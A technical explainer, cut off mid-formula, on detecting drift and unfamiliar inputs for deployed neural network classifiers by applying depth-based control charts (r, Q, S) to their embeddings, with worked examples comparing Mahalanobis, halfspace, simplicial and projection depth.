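# Monitoring Deployed Neural Networks with Control Charts on Their Embeddings

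## Classifiers in use, embeddings and control charts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat", "dog" or "truck" for a photograph. For images, text and sound, it is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with numbers tuned on labelled examples. Once in use, the network receives unlabelled inputs, and it stays as accurate as it was on the old examples only while the new inputs resemble them. Factories have used control charts for about a century to detect changes in a production process, and similar charts can help detect changes in a network's inputs. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) applies control charts to embeddings, which are intermediate values the network computes before giving its answer.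 The charts raise an alarm when a new embedding lies unusually far out relative to the training embeddings of the predicted class.

### From an input to a class

A neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel. Each unit of the next layer, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of those numbers and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In the notation of Malinovskaya (2024), in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Networks*, a doctoral thesis, the two steps for neuron j are

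I_j = Σ_i ϑ_ij x_i  and  O_j = ω(I_j),

where the x_i are the values in the layer before, the ϑ_ij are the weights and ω is the activation function. (Most networks also add a constant to the sum.) The results O_j become the inputs of the following layer, and so on to the end. The layers between the first and the last are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs agree with the known labels as well as they can. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so that an identical input gives identical values in every layer, today or in a year.

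The last layer produces one raw value z_c for each class c, and the softmax function converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

s_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Raw values of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give softmax scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "cat". The scores add up to 1 over the classes the network has, whatever the input is, so even a photograph of a teapot can get a high score for cat, dog or truck. People often read the highest softmax score as the classifier's confidence, but that reading needs some care for this reason.

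An embedding is the vector of values that a hidden layer, here one near the output, produces for an input. Malinovskaya and colleagues take it before the activation function, so it consists of the sums I_j. It is usually much shorter than the input. In their experiment on images, the input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the embedding has 16. Larger networks have longer embeddings, such as the 1,024 numbers in SwinV2-B, an image model that Müller and Hein examined in *Mahalanobis++* (2025).

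Embeddings can reveal a problem because a network that classifies well has to give similar late-layer values to inputs of the same class. The training embeddings of cats therefore form one cloud and those of dogs another. An input of a kind absent from training, such as a teapot, may then produce values outside the typical range for its predicted class. This isn't guaranteed, because training rewards separating the known classes from one another but doesn't force the embeddings of other kinds of input away from them.

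### What can change after deployment

The simplest problem for a deployed classifier is an input from a new class, which computer scientists call novelty. For example, a network that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs has no correct output for a photograph of a rabbit.

A shift in the inputs changes how members of each class look, but not the classes themselves. Suppose a supermarket replaces the camera above its self-service scales, and every picture of a banana comes out darker and bluer. The network's training set contained no pictures like these. If X is the input and Y is the label, the distribution P(X) has changed, but the rule linking label to input, P(Y | X), has not. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call this data drift or covariate drift in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works.

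The rule linking inputs to labels can also change. If a subscriber welcomed a shop's weekly newsletter last year but now considers it spam, the same text needs a different label. This change in P(Y | X) is concept drift in the strict sense. Malinovskaya and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change in the data distribution that makes a model inaccurate or obsolete, which includes the banana example.

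Because the network's weights are fixed, charts of its embeddings or softmax scores cannot detect concept drift in the strict sense, a change in P(Y | X) alone. A newsletter that readers no longer want has the same embedding and softmax scores as when they welcomed it, so neither chart can react if nothing else changes. In practice the inputs often change too, as when senders reword their messages while readers lose patience, and a monitor may then detect that shift. Charting P(Y | X) itself requires the true answers. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) does this for the last layer of a network. The "score" in its title is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights, which is unrelated to softmax scores, and calculating it requires the observed response to each new input.

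### Scarce labels, and where a monitor can measure

Measuring a classifier's error rate requires true labels, but classifiers are usually deployed so that nobody has to label every input by hand. The labels that do arrive tend to come late, as when a borrower defaults a year after the loan, or selectively, as when users report spam in their inbox but never check the junk folder. Naveed and colleagues find that true labels are often unavailable while a system runs, so monitoring relies on shifts in the inputs and predictions as proxies for accuracy. These proxies are imperfect because inputs can drift without harming the predictions, and predictions can get worse without any drift in the inputs, as in the newsletter example.

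A monitor can measure the input, the embedding, the output (typically the softmax scores), or the labels, if and when they arrive.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. The chart plots a measurement against time. A centre line marks the average, and two control limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below it. If a machine fills bottles with 500 ml on average, with a standard deviation of 2 ml, the limits are 494 ml and 506 ml. A bottle with 507 ml sets off an alarm, which means only that somebody should look for a cause.

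Statisticians call a process in control while its values come from the same distribution as the reference data, and out of control once they come from a different one. A classifier that is in control still makes its usual mistakes, so a network that is 90% accurate on its original kind of data will still get about one input in ten wrong.

Control charting has two phases. In Phase I, the analyst collects reference data, checks that the process was stable during collection, and sets the limits. In Phase II, the analyst compares each new value with those limits. For a neural network, the Phase I data come from the training set, where the labels are known. Malinovskaya and colleagues use a subset of it for each class and include only examples that the network classified correctly. Phase II begins at deployment, when a hypothesis test checks whether each new input's embedding comes from the same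 distribution as the reference embeddings of the predicted class. If the network classifies cats and dogs, the test can reject a rabbit, but it can also reject an ordinary dog misclassified as a cat, because the chart compares the dog's embedding with those of cats.

The false-alarm rate α is the probability that an in-control value sets off an alarm, and β is the probability that an out-of-control value does not. Tighter limits lower β but raise α, so quicker detection comes with more false alarms. Malinovskaya and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" only for Phase I. For Phase II they report the signal rate, the share of new in-control inputs that set off an alarm, and the correct detection rate, the share of out-of-control inputs that do. The separate names are useful because a chart can have the intended α on the reference data but a very different false-alarm rate on new data. In one simulation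 in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, control limits from an earlier method gave a false-alarm rate nearly 100 times the intended 0.001.

The average run length expresses the same thing as a waiting time: the expected number of inputs up to and including the first alarm. Suppose that the plotted values are independent and in control. The first alarm falls on the n-th input if the n − 1 inputs before it pass quietly and the n-th does not, which has probability

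(1 − α)^(n−1) · α.

The mean of this distribution is 1/α. For normally distributed data and limits at three standard deviations, α is 0.0027. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts, gives the resulting average as one false alarm in about 370 data points. At α = 0.05, the average run length between false alarms is 1/0.05 = 20 inputs.

The wait for a false alarm varies widely around that average. The chance of at least one within the first 14 inputs is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, while 36% of runs have none in the first 20. At this setting, a service that classifies 10,000 images a day would produce around 500 false alarms a day, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a change. The 51% and 36% figures assume that the inputs are independent. Successive frames of a video are not, so their alarms come in clumps, and the wait for the first one need not average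 1/α.

After a change, the chart takes an average of 1/(1 − β) inputs to signal, where β is the probability that it misses an out-of-control input, provided that the new state persists. For example, a chart that detects 80% of out-of-control inputs signals after an average of 1.25 inputs.

### Many values at once, and Hotelling's T²

Shewhart's chart follows one number, and an embedding has 16 or 1,024. Running a separate chart for each number increases the chance of a false alarm. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives the probability that at least one of p independent charts with three-standard-deviation limits raises a false alarm as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p. For 16 values, this is 4.2% per input, or about one false alarm every 24 inputs, compared with one every 370 for a single chart. For 1,024 values, it is 94% per input.

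Wider limits fix this when the values are independent. When the values are correlated, as the neurons of one layer may well be, wider limits make it easier to miss a point whose values are each ordinary but whose combination is very unusual. For example, a height of 190 cm is unremarkable in an adult and so is a weight of 50 kg, but few people have both. The same chapter has an example with 20 groups of measurements on two correlated properties. Separate charts for the two properties give no alarm, yet groups 10 and 20 lie outside the region where pairs of values normally fall.

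The chart that finds them is Hotelling's T² chart, the standard one for several measurements at once. For a single new vector x it plots

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the mean of the reference data and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. T² is thus a squared distance from the centre, measured in units of the spread in each direction. Points with equal T² lie on an ellipse, or on its counterpart in more dimensions, and the control limit is one such ellipse.

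The size of the ellipse is where the normal distribution comes in. If the data are normal and their mean and covariance are known, T² follows the χ² distribution with p degrees of freedom, and the limit can come out of a table. With 16 values and α = 0.05 it is 26.3. (When Phase I has to supply estimates of the mean and covariance, a somewhat larger limit based on the F distribution takes its place.)

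Embeddings have no guaranteed distribution. Training shapes them to help predict the labels, and Malinovskaya and colleagues treat their distribution as unknown. They note that a network could be trained so that its embeddings follow a chosen distribution, but they find this too restrictive in practice. Müller and Hein compared real embeddings from SwinV2-B with artificial ones drawn from normal distributions, which they had fitted to the model's training embeddings, one per class with a shared covariance matrix. Vectors from a normal distribution in a thousand dimensions should nearly all have about the same length. The lengths of the artificial embeddings hardly varied, but those of the real ones varied widely and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Several other image models also showed heavy tails, although the embeddings of one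 vision transformer, trained with a particular recipe of data augmentation and regularization, were close to normal.

The misfit is common but not universal, and the shared covariance matrix probably exaggerates it. Pooled data from classes with different spreads look heavy-tailed even if every class is normal. A separate T² chart for each class, with its own S, would avoid that part of the misfit. But the lengths also varied within single classes more than the fitted model allows, which is harder to attribute to pooling. Even so, the normal assumption has stayed in use. *MahaVar* (2026), which builds a detector of unfamiliar inputs on T²-type distances, still states it as the basis of the older detectors in that family.

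A poor fit to the normal distribution harms a T² chart in two ways. First, the tabulated limit no longer gives the chosen α, especially when α is small. For example, a single variable with moderately heavy tails (Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation) falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 1.2% of the time, more than four times the normal 0.27%. An analyst can easily fix this by taking the limit from the reference data instead of the table. Second, the chart's elliptical boundary may not match the shape of the data, which is harder to fix. If the embeddings of a class form a lopsided or curved cloud, an ellipse around it includes empty regions where unusual inputs can go undetected and excludes some regions where ordinary inputs fall.

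### Where the method came from

The statistical half of the method goes back to 1993, when Regina Liu and Kesar Singh proposed a quality index for manufacturing based on data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud of points. Depth ranks points of any dimension from the centre outwards. Zuo and He (2006), in *On the Limiting Distributions of Multivariate Depth-Based Rank Sum Statistics*, describe the 1993 statistic as an extension of the Wilcoxon rank sum test, which compares two samples of single numbers by their ranks. Liu and Singh had conjectured how their statistic behaves in large samples, and Zuo and He proved the conjecture.

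*Control Charts for Multivariate Processes* (Liu, 1995) introduced control charts based on depth ranks. These charts do not assume normality and are as easy to read as a chart of one variable. They respond to an increase in spread as well as a shift of the centre, whereas the existing methods, according to Liu, detected only the shift. Later work added depth-based charts with moving averages and charts for location or variability alone.

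Researchers had also combined neural networks and control charts before, mostly using the network to improve the chart. When they applied the charts to classifiers, they had largely charted error rates, which requires labels. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto applied Liu's charts to the embeddings of a network in use, without labels for the new inputs. They posted a preprint in 2022, and *Technometrics* published the paper, *Statistical Process Monitoring of Artificial Neural Networks*, in its first issue of 2024.

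## Data depth as a measure of how central a point is

A data depth gives a high number to a point in the middle of a cloud of reference points and a low number to a point at the edge or beyond. For points on a line, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2015), in *Statistical depth meets computational geometry*, give the smallest and largest values depth 1, the second smallest and second largest depth 2, and so on inwards to the median.

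In two or more dimensions no point is the smallest or the largest, and statisticians have extended depth to this case in many ways. Malinovskaya and colleagues tried four depth measures on embeddings: Mahalanobis, halfspace, simplicial and projection depth. The four usually give similar results in the middle of a well-behaved cloud of points but differ at its edge and outside it, where monitoring most needs a reliable measure.

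### Properties of a good depth

Pandolfo, Iorio and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate process control charts based on the Lp depth*, list four desirable properties of a depth function, following earlier work by Zuo and Serfling. D(z | X) denotes the depth of a point z in a cloud of points X.

- Affine invariance: D(Az + b | AX + b) = D(z | X) for every invertible matrix A and every vector b. Shifting, rotating or stretching the cloud and the point together changes nothing, so a neuron with values in the hundreds does not outweigh one with values near 1.
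- Maximality at the centre: if the cloud has a centre of symmetry, the depth is greatest there.
- Monotonicity: the depth never rises as a point moves away from the deepest point along a straight line.
- Vanishing at infinity: the depth approaches zero as a point moves ever further out.

Not every depth has all four properties. The properties also assume that the data have a single center. If the embeddings of one class form two separate clumps, a point in the empty gap between them can get a high depth although nothing like it occurs in the reference sample. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) describes this as a weakness of halfspace depth. The same problem is a reason to compare a new embedding with one class at a time, because a good classifier separates its classes into clumps by design.

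### Mahalanobis depth

Mosler and Mozharovskyi (2020), in *Choosing among notions of multivariate depth statistics*, describe the Mahalanobis distance from the mean as the classical measure of how outlying a point is. Its square is Hotelling's T², and Mahalanobis depth turns that into a number between 0 and 1:

D_M(z) = 1 / (1 + T²).

The depth falls whenever T² rises, so it ranks points in the reverse order of T², and in the plane points of equal depth lie on the same ellipses. A rank chart that uses this depth therefore keeps the elliptical boundary of the T² chart. Pandolfo and colleagues note that the depth depends only on the mean and covariance and does not reflect any asymmetry in the data.

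Mahalanobis depth takes by far the least computation of the four depth measures. The computer inverts the covariance matrix once, and each new point in d dimensions then takes roughly d² multiplications, or 256 for an embedding of 16 values, regardless of the size of the reference sample.

### Halfspace depth

John Tukey proposed halfspace depth in 1975, and many authors call it Tukey depth. In the plane, draw a line through the new point and count the reference points on one side, including any on the line itself. Then turn the line through a full circle and keep the smallest count. As a share of the n reference points, the depth is

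D_H(z) = (1/n) · min over u of #{i : ⟨u, x_i⟩ ≥ ⟨u, z⟩},

where u runs over all directions of length 1, ⟨u, x⟩ is the position of x along the direction u, and # counts the points that meet the condition. At the edge of a cloud, some line has almost nothing behind it. In the middle, every line has a good share of the points on both sides.

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi prove that finding the halfspace depth of a point z is equivalent to a classification problem. The task is to find the straight boundary that separates z from as many reference points as possible. The share of reference points left on the same side as z is its halfspace depth. If a boundary can separate z from all the reference points, its depth is zero.

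The depth makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. According to *Anomaly detection* (Mozharovskyi, 2022), it is also robust, so a few outlying reference points hardly change it. The maximum depth depends on the point cloud, but the centerpoint theorem, the starting point of *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (2026), guarantees that some point has a depth of at least 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. This bound is 1/3 in the plane and 1/17 in 16 dimensions.

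Halfspace depth is hard to compute because it is a minimum over infinitely many directions. For a finite sample, the count changes only when the boundary crosses a reference point, so a finite set of directions is enough. Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2014) use this in *Exact computation of the halfspace depth* to compute the exact depth in any dimension. But the number of directions needed grows very quickly with the dimension, so in practice people try a large number of directions and keep the smallest count.

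### A cloud of five points

Suppose the reference points are (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and two new points arrive, (1, 0) and (3, 0).

For Mahalanobis depth, the mean is (0, 0). The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 8, so the horizontal variance is 8/(n − 1) = 8/4 = 2. The vertical variance is also 2 and the covariance is 0, so T² is the squared distance from the origin divided by 2. The point (3, 0) has T² = 9/2 = 4.5, and its depth is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 0.18.

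The halfspace depth of (1, 0) is 1/5, because the vertical line through it has only (2, 0) on its right, and no other line through it has fewer points on one side. The depth of (3, 0) is 0, because the vertical line through it has nothing on its right. The depth of the origin is 3/5, because every line through it has at least three of the five points on each side, counting points on the line, including the origin.

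| Point | T² | Mahalanobis depth | Halfspace depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0), new | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| (3, 0), new | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0 |

Both depths rank the origin as most central and (3, 0) as least central. Mahalanobis depth falls smoothly in between. Halfspace depth changes in steps of 1/n, so it gives (1, 0) the same value as the outer reference points, which are twice as far out. With thousands of reference points the steps become tiny, but halfspace depth is still exactly 0 at (3, 0), as it would be at (300, 0).

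### Simplicial depth

Regina Liu introduced simplicial depth in 1990 and based her control charts on it. In the plane, form every triangle that has three reference points as its corners. The depth of a new point is the share of these triangles that contain it. In three dimensions tetrahedra replace the triangles, and in d dimensions the figure is a simplex with d + 1 corners:

D_S(z) = (number of simplices that contain z) / C(n, d + 1),

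where C(n, d + 1) is the number of ways to choose d + 1 of the n reference points. A central point lies in many of these simplices and a point near the edge in few.

The definition must specify whether a simplex includes its boundary, because this choice can determine whether a chart detects anything at all. Liu included the boundary (closed simplices), while Malinovskaya and colleagues exclude it (open simplices). *Monitoring Strategies for Chatter Detection In a Drilling Process* (Messaoud, 2006) uses a later compromise that averages the two depths. With a single triangle, a point on one of its edges has depth 1 under Liu's rule, 0 with open triangles and 0.5 under the compromise.

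The number of simplices formed by n points in d dimensions grows like n^(d+1). A sample of 100 points in three dimensions has 3.9 million tetrahedra, and 3,000 points in 16 dimensions have about 3 × 10⁴⁴ simplices. In *seMCD*, Gnettner, Kirch and Nieto-Reyes (2025) list faster exact algorithms, whose running time grows like n log n in two dimensions, n² in three, n⁴ in four and n^d log n in five or more. These are still impractical in 16 dimensions. Messaoud found in 2006 that simulations with more than 200 reference points were extremely slow even in two dimensions. For this reason, Malinovskaya and colleagues computed simplicial depth only for embeddings of three values.

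### Projection depth

Projection depth looks at the shadow of the cloud on a line. For each direction u, it measures how far the new point falls from the median of the shadow, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the reference points from their own median. The direction in which the point looks most extreme then sets the depth:

D_P(z) = 1 / (1 + max over u of |⟨u, z⟩ − med⟨u, X⟩| / MAD⟨u, X⟩).

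The ratio is finite, so the depth is positive everywhere and keeps falling as a point moves further away. The median and the MAD are also less affected by outliers in the reference sample than a mean and a standard deviation.

It breaks down for the five-point cloud. Three of the five points have horizontal coordinate 0, so the MAD in that direction is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Something similar could happen to embeddings taken after an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, since the MAD at a neuron would be 0 if more than half of a class had a zero there. Malinovskaya and colleagues avoid this by taking the embedding before the activation function.

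Computing the maximum exactly takes a lot of computation, so the paper uses three algorithms to search for the direction in which the point looks most extreme. Coordinate descent improves one component of the direction at a time. The Nelder–Mead method moves a small group of trial directions towards more extreme results. Refined random search tries random directions, picks the most extreme one, and searches again in a narrower region around it. All three can miss the most extreme direction, which always makes the point look deeper than it is.

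### Points outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a cloud of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Halfspace and simplicial depth are both zero everywhere outside the hull, because a straight cut can separate any point there from the whole cloud, and no simplex with corners at the cloud's points contains it. Neither depth can therefore rank points outside the hull by how far out they are.

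How often a control chart raises false alarms for points outside the convex hull of the reference points depends on the depth of the reference points at the hull's corners. The chart computes the share of reference points whose depth is no greater than the new point's, and it raises an alarm if this share is at most α. With halfspace depth, every reference point has a depth of at least 1/n, while a new point outside the hull has a depth of zero. The share is therefore zero, and the chart always raises an alarm, however small α is, even if the new point belongs to the class.

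With open simplices, by contrast, the corners of the hull have depth zero, as do points outside it, because they lie inside no open simplex. If the corners make up 24% of the sample, a new point outside the hull gets a rank of 0.24, however far away it is. That is well above an α of 0.05, so the chart doesn't signal.

In a sample of 3,000 points from a normal distribution, well under 1% are corners of the convex hull in the plane, but most are corners in 16 dimensions. A point from the standard normal distribution in 16 dimensions is typically at a distance of about 4 from the centre. Along the direction of that point, the positions of the other points are standard normal numbers, and the largest of 3,000 such numbers is typically about 3.5. The point therefore usually lies beyond all the others in that direction, which puts it outside their hull. Averaged over all distances from the centre,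 this one direction is enough to place more than two thirds of new points outside the hull of 3,000 reference points, and considering other directions can only raise that share.

Correlation between the neurons makes no difference here, because stretching a cloud of points doesn't move any of them on or off the hull. Real embeddings often aren't normally distributed, so the exact share will differ. But in 16 dimensions, a chart with plain halfspace depth would probably raise false alarms on a large share of ordinary inputs.

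Halfspace depth is a minimum over very many directions, so it tends to find one in which the reference sample happens to be thin, and the depth comes out too low. *Distributionally Robust Halfspace Depth* (Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi, 2021) allows for this error in the sample by letting its mass move by a limited amount δ and computing the most that could then lie in each halfspace. As δ shrinks to zero, the result approaches the ordinary depth.

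In the five-point cloud, suppose each reference point has a mass of 0.2 and the total mass times distance moved can be at most δ = 0.1. No reference points lie to the right of (3, 0), but half the mass at (2, 0) can move the one unit to reach it, which gives it a depth of 0.1. The point (4, 0) is two units from (2, 0), so only a quarter of that mass can reach it, and its depth is 0.05. The depth now ranks the points outside the hull, and it also breaks the tie between (1, 0) and (2, 0), which have depths of 0.30 and 0.25.

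The drawback is an extra setting, δ. Because δ is a distance, rescaling one neuron's values changes the depth unless the analyst standardizes the embeddings first.

### Skewed clouds

Projection depth can still rank points outside the convex hull. However, its usual form divides distances on both sides of the median by the same median absolute deviation (MAD), so the depths are misleading if the cloud has a long tail on one side.

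The five reference values −2, −1, 0, 4 and 8 have a median of 0 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 2. A new value of −6 lies three MADs from the median, so its depth is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The reference value 8 lies four MADs away, so its depth is 0.2. By this measure, −6 is more central than 8, although it is three times as far from the median as −2, the farthest reference value on its side.

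The asymmetric version measures each side by its own spread. Leone, Mozharovskyi and Bounie (2025), in *Massive parallelization of projection-based depths*, give its form along a single direction as

D_AP(y) = 1 / (1 + max(y − med, 0) / MAD₊),

where MAD₊ is the median of the positive deviations from the median. The search covers every direction and its opposite, so both sides get their turn. In the example, the typical deviation is 6 on the right and 1.5 on the left. The value 8 now gets a depth of 0.43, and −6 gets 1/(1 + 6/1.5) = 0.2, the lowest of all.

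Mahalanobis depth also treats opposite sides alike, but it gets this example right because the long tail raises the mean to 1.8 and the variance to 17.2, which gives 8 a depth of 0.31 and −6 a depth of 0.22. The tail barely changes the median and the MAD. This makes them robust against stray reference points, but here the tail is part of the class, and symmetric projection depth ranks its points lowest.

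### A simulated test

Malinovskaya and colleagues compared the depths on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. They drew two classes of inputs from seven-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1 in every dimension. The means were all 0 for one class and all 10 for the other. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to separate the classes, using 100 examples of each, and took the embeddings from the three neurons of its last hidden layer. The network classified all 200 training points correctly, so they used all of them as reference points.

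The test data were 50 new points from the two classes and 50 foreign points from a normal distribution with every mean at 5, halfway between the classes. The network put all the foreign points in class 2. With α = 0.05, about 5% of the new points from the two classes should set off an alarm, and ideally all the foreign points should.

| Depth | Alarms on normal points | Alarms on foreign points |
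|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 8% | 100% |
| Robust halfspace | 10% | 100% |
| Asymmetric projection, three algorithms | 4–8% | 100% |
| Symmetric projection, three algorithms | 6–10% | 6–14% |
| Simplicial | 0% | 0% |

Simplicial depth failed completely. In class 2, 24% of the reference points had a depth of zero, so even a new point with depth zero had a rank of at least 0.24, and the chart could not raise an alarm. These reference points are presumably the corners of the hull, which no open simplex contains. Malinovskaya and colleagues instead attribute the zeros to depth being zero outside the hull, but no reference point can lie outside the hull of its own sample. Closed simplices would have given the corners a positive depth and let the chart detect the foreign points, but they would also have produced many false alarms. If about a quarter of the sample points are corners, about a quarter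 of new points from the same class should fall outside the hull.

Symmetric projection depth found only 3 to 7 of the 50 foreign points, depending on the search algorithm. Malinovskaya and colleagues attribute this to the asymmetry of the embedding cloud. Asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis depth is just as symmetric and found all 50. Judging by the values on the line, the reference points probably also had a tail that the MAD did not capture, so that more than 5% of them ranked below the foreign points.

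The test identifies depths that fail more reliably than it ranks those that succeed. The foreign inputs lay five standard deviations from both classes in each of seven dimensions, so detecting all of them was easy. The alarm rates on normal points don't separate the successful depths either. The difference between 4% and 10% is three points out of 50, and a chart with a true rate of 5% would raise five or more alarms about one time in ten.

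Malinovskaya and colleagues recommend asymmetric projection depth with the Nelder–Mead search because it follows the shape of the data cloud and still ranks points outside the convex hull. They accept the symmetric version for embeddings that scatter symmetrically, and the two versions did about equally well on real images.

### Computation time

The depth calculation takes most of the monitor's time. For embeddings of 16 values and 3,000 reference points, Malinovskaya and colleagues usually needed more than 10 seconds to score a point with any depth except Mahalanobis, whereas a network can classify an image in under 0.1 seconds. At 10 seconds per point, a service that receives 10,000 images a day would need about 28 hours of computing to check them. Setting up the chart also requires scoring every reference point once, which takes over eight hours per class at the same speed.

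Graphics processors have since removed much of this obstacle. Leone and colleagues, whose team includes one of the developers of the embedding charts, rewrote refined random search to evaluate thousands of directions at the same time. Each round shrinks the search region by a fixed factor (0.9 worked best) and can start only after the previous one finishes, but the directions within a round are independent of each other.

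Scoring one point against 10,000 reference points along 10,000 directions took 0.03 seconds on a laptop's graphics card, and the time hardly changed between 5 and 150 dimensions. With 100,000 directions it took about 0.3 seconds. Leone and colleagues report speeds up to 7,000 times those of the earlier software. The 10-second figure comes from different settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but scoring a point can now take about as long as classifying an image.

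Even with a fast search, finding the right direction gets harder as the dimension grows. Leone and colleagues checked how well the depths order points from a normal distribution, where the true density gives the correct order. Their rank correlations (Kendall's τ) imply that in 10 dimensions, symmetric projection depth put 99.5% of pairs of points in the right order, the asymmetric version 97.7% and Mahalanobis depth 99.6%. In 150 dimensions, the figures were 96%, 87% and 99%. The asymmetric version, which is the one recommended for embeddings, lost the most accuracy, even with 100,000 directions per point.

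Mahalanobis depth has an advantage on such data because the contours are ellipses. With extremely heavy tails in 50 dimensions, its share fell to 97%, compared with 99% for both projection depths. Replacing the ordinary mean and covariance with robust estimates brought it back to 99.9%. None of these comparisons used a skewed cloud, the case that most favours the asymmetric projection depth.

Other recent work also uses random directions. *On the continuity of the Tukey depth function for fuzzy data* (2026), which extends halfspace depth to imprecise measurements, approximates the minimum this way. *A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data* (2025) uses n · 2^(d−1) directions for n points in d dimensions, up to a maximum of 50,000. With 3,000 points, the formula exceeds that maximum from six dimensions on, and in 16 dimensions it would give 98 million directions. *Centerpoints with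 Few Radon Points* studies faster ways to find a deep point, which is a different problem because a monitor has to score the points it receives.

For simplicial depth, Gnettner and colleagues draw random simplices and stop once they can tell, with a chosen probability of error, whether the depth is above or below a threshold. This suits a control chart, which needs only that decision, and it often takes far fewer draws than the 100,000 used in some earlier work. The method works for depths that are averages, such as simplicial depth, but not for halfspace depth, which is a minimum. It wouldn't make simplicial depth useful for embeddings with many dimensions. In a symmetric cloud in d dimensions, even the exact centre lies in only one of every 2^d random simplices, or one in 65,536 for 16 dimensions, and points outside the convex hull lie in none.

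Castellanos and Mozharovskyi instead redefine depth. They still separate the new point from the cloud, but replace the count of points on the wrong side with the smoother loss of a standard classifier, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine. For logistic regression, computing time grows only in proportion to n · d, apart from a factor for the desired precision. A support vector machine can also handle a class with several clumps, but its computing time generally grows roughly as n². Both require fitting a new classifier for every point the monitor scores. The analyst must also limit the classifier's flexibility, because a classifier that can separate any point from the cloud would give every point a depth of zero.

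## The r, Q and S charts and their control limits

A depth of 0.18 is hard to interpret on its own, because depth measures have different scales and each class has a different distribution of embeddings. Liu's charts therefore convert each depth to a rank. Ranks have the same scale for every class and depth measure, so a single control limit works for all of them. The r chart plots the rank of each input, the Q chart plots the average rank of a batch, and the S chart plots a running total.

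### What the charts test

Write Ξ_c for the distribution of the embeddings of class c. A new input has a true class y, which nobody knows, and a predicted class ŷ. For each input, Malinovskaya and colleagues test the null hypothesis

H₀: Ξ_y = Ξ_ŷ

against the alternative H₁ that the input's distribution has a different location from that of the predicted class, a larger spread, or both.

The alternative hypothesis covers both a foreign input, such as the rabbit, and an ordinary input that the network misclassified, such as the dog taken for a cat. Only the rabbit indicates a change in the data, but the alarm is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a label or another method.

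The hypotheses leave out a third case, the banana photographed by a new camera. The network can still classify it correctly, in which case H₀ holds as written, but its embedding may lie far from those of the training bananas. The chart can then raise an alarm, because it only compares the embedding with the reference sample.

The test is one-sided. If new embeddings lie closer to the centre of the class than the reference points do, their ranks go up, and none of the three charts flags this.

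### The r chart

For a new embedding z and a reference sample x₁, …, x_n of the predicted class, the rank statistic is

r(z) = #{i : D(x_i) ≤ D(z)} / n,

the share of reference points that are no more central than z. A rank of 0.7 means that 70% of the reference points are at most as deep as the new one. A rank of 0.01 puts the new point among the most outlying 1%.

When the process is in control, r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose first that the reference sample is unlimited, and let d_t be the depth such that a fraction t of the class has depth d_t or less. Then r(z) ≤ t exactly when D(z) ≤ d_t, which has probability t for a new member of the class. So P(r ≤ t) = t for every t, whatever the shape of the class's distribution.

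The r chart signals an alarm when r ≤ α. When the process is in control, this happens with probability α, so the control limit is α and the average run length between false alarms is 1/α. The chart has no upper limit, and its centre line is at 0.5.

In *Control Charts based on parameter depths*, Cascos and López-Díaz prove that the ranks are uniformly distributed for a more general kind of depth. They require the depth of a random in-control point to have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. For a finite reference sample, the ranks approach a uniform distribution as the sample grows, if the sample depth converges uniformly to the true depth. They also describe a chart that plots the depth itself, with the α-quantile of the reference depths as its limit. This chart gives the same alarms as the r chart, but its limit would differ from class to class.

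The five-point cloud from the previous section has its reference points at (0, 0), (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Its ranks are the same for Mahalanobis and halfspace depth:

| Point | Reference points no deeper | r |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| (1, 0), new | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| (3, 0), new | 0 of 5 | 0 |

At α = 0.05, the chart raises an alarm for (3, 0) and accepts (1, 0). But with Mahalanobis depth it would also raise an alarm for (2.1, 0), which lies just beyond the outermost reference points. Five reference points are too few to tell whether (2.1, 0) is unusual for the class.

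### How many reference points the r chart needs

Take n reference points and one new point from the same class, and suppose there are no ties. If the depth treats all n + 1 points alike, the new point is equally likely to take any place in the order. It is the least deep of all with probability 1/(n + 1). Its rank is then 0, and the chart raises an alarm however small α is. More generally,

P(r ≤ α) = (⌊nα⌋ + 1) / (n + 1),

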